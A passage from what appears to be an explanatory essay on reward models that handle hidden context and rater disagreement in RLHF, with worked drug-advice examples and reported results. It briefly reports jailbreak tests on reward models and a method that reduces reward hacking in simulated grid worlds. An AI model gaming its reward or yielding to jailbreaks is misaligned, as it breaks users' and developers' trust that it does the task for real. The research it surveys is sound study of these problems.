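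Laidlaw and Russell partly relax this requirement. In their example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack, and the learner may not know whether the doctor used the whole medical record or only blood pressure and heart rate. Under some technical conditions, the learner can still work out both the information used and the value of $c$. But the guarantee then requires far more data, because for small errors, halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The learner must also know how the observations relate to the correct decisions, which Laidlaw and Russell admit it rarely does in practice.

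A developer can satisfy the main requirement by telling raters the risk. Raters might read that stopping suddenly harms 5, 10, 20 or 40 percent of patients and then choose between the two pieces of advice. A rater who switches to the slow reduction between 10 and 20 percent considers dangerous advice between four and nine times as bad as needless side effects. If the developer chose each risk based on the previous answer, four answers from a consistent rater would narrow $c$ to a range of about 0.06. This works only if raters believe the stated risk and weigh each harm by its probability, which people often don't do. The method also measures only the trade-off between these two kinds of mistake, so it wouldn't help with the pharmacist's choice between candour and kindness.

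### Reward models with hidden context

Another approach keeps the rating task the same and changes what the reward model learns. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the goal they were judging by, or a passing lapse.

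"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that when ratings depend on context the model can't see, a Bradley–Terry model trained on evenly sampled pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average chance of beating the others. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. Suppose 80 percent of users find information about grants for poor students slightly annoying (−0.1) and 20 percent find it very valuable (+1). The information is worth 0.12 on average, but four in five users prefer an answer without it, so the model scores the answer that includes it 1.39 lower. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the correct order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

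Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer $y$ has a mean $\mu_y$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_y$, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the same normal-curve function as in Alvarez and Brehm's model. The model in *Diverging Preferences* that gives each answer a range of scores is a later relative.

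One test of whether the spread detects hidden context used a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The answers themselves accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the model's scores when it was trained on the helpfulness ratings, and 77 percent when it was trained on the harmlessness ratings. When the two were mixed with no indication of which was which, the figure fell to 53 percent, so the method did detect that context was missing.

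You can't tell from the spread whether raters differ in their beliefs or their priorities. Suppose A is better by 0.8 for half of the raters and B is better by 0.8 for the other half. The halves may differ in what they believe about the drug, or in whether they care more about candour or kindness. Every pick has the same probability in both cases, and the reward model learns only from picks, so it will find the same means and the same spread however much data it has. The same is true of a single rater whose beliefs or priorities vary from day to day. Siththaranjan and colleagues advise developers to examine the answers with a large spread by hand, and a person who reads them might well notice that one dispute is about withdrawal symptoms and another about tone.

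They also propose using the spread automatically, by judging each answer by a very low point in its distribution. This helped against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make an AI system give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. One version of the new method did so for 32 percent when it used average scores, but for only 13 percent when it used the lowest 1 percent of each distribution. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

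In that test the conflict was between two known goals, and caution was a sensible way to resolve it. The same rule would work badly for the patient. Suppose advice to reduce the dose slowly has a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 because many raters don't know the drug, while "ask your doctor" has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The 1st percentile of a normal distribution is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the specific advice scores −1.36 and the vague answer scores −0.23. The system learns to be vague about a question that a leaflet could answer. If the spread came from a conflict over candour instead, the same penalty would teach the system to avoid candid answers.

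### Newer methods that use spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, tackle another weakness of models with a mean and a spread. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the formula for $P(A \text{ beats } B)$ unchanged, so comparisons can't fix the size of the spread. They add two rough labels for each answer, which state whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on the normal curve that match the chances of exceeding them, then

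$$\sigma = \frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84 percent chance of passing the first and a 16 percent chance of passing the second, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the chances are 69 and 31 percent, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. We can therefore use the labels to tell an answer that everybody finds middling from one that some people love and others hate. The method did better than competing methods on four datasets with divided preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

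Fang and colleagues interpret the spread as a sign of diverse preferences but don't test this. The extra labels in their experiments came from other reward models or AI judges, so they give no direct evidence of what the human raters knew or valued. Labels from people wouldn't solve the problem either, since a rater who lacks knowledge can call an answer good or bad as easily as one who is torn between values.

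Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes almost the opposite, that wide disagreement among annotators is a sign that the reward itself may be wrong. The method reduces the reward for an action when annotators' scores vary or when several copies of the learning system estimate its value differently. In simulated grid worlds with three simulated annotators, this cut reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing what people wanted, by up to 93.6 percent.

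The assumption holds when raters disagree because they are guessing. It fails for the patient's pair of answers when raters understand both but disagree about how candid to be, because the scores then vary widely even though nobody has made a mistake. It also fails when raters share a false belief, such as that stopping suddenly is harmless, because their scores then agree and the dangerous advice keeps its full reward.

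Some methods distinguish ignorance from noise, but the ignorance they measure is the reward model's, not the raters'. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to measure how uncertain a reward model's scores are because of limited training data, such as training several models and checking how much their scores differ. Developers use these estimates to penalise or filter out doubtful answers, to give some ratings less weight, or to decide which pairs need more labels. More data reduce this uncertainty even if the raters know nothing. After 10,000 guesses that split evenly, the estimated lead is zero with a standard error of only 0.02. The models would all score the two pieces of advice as equally good, so a program that requests labels where scores differ between models would not request more for this pair, although one pharmacist's rating would be more informative than all the guesses.

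Other methods treat the spread as a difference between people and try to serve each person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden variable for each user and adapts the rewards to it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate goals and looks for behaviour that can't be improved for one group without making it worse for another. Both approaches suit people who disagree about candour, since each patient can get the tone he prefers. But if users differ in what they believe about the drug, a system that adapts to each user could learn to tell patients to stop taking it tomorrow if they think stopping is safe.
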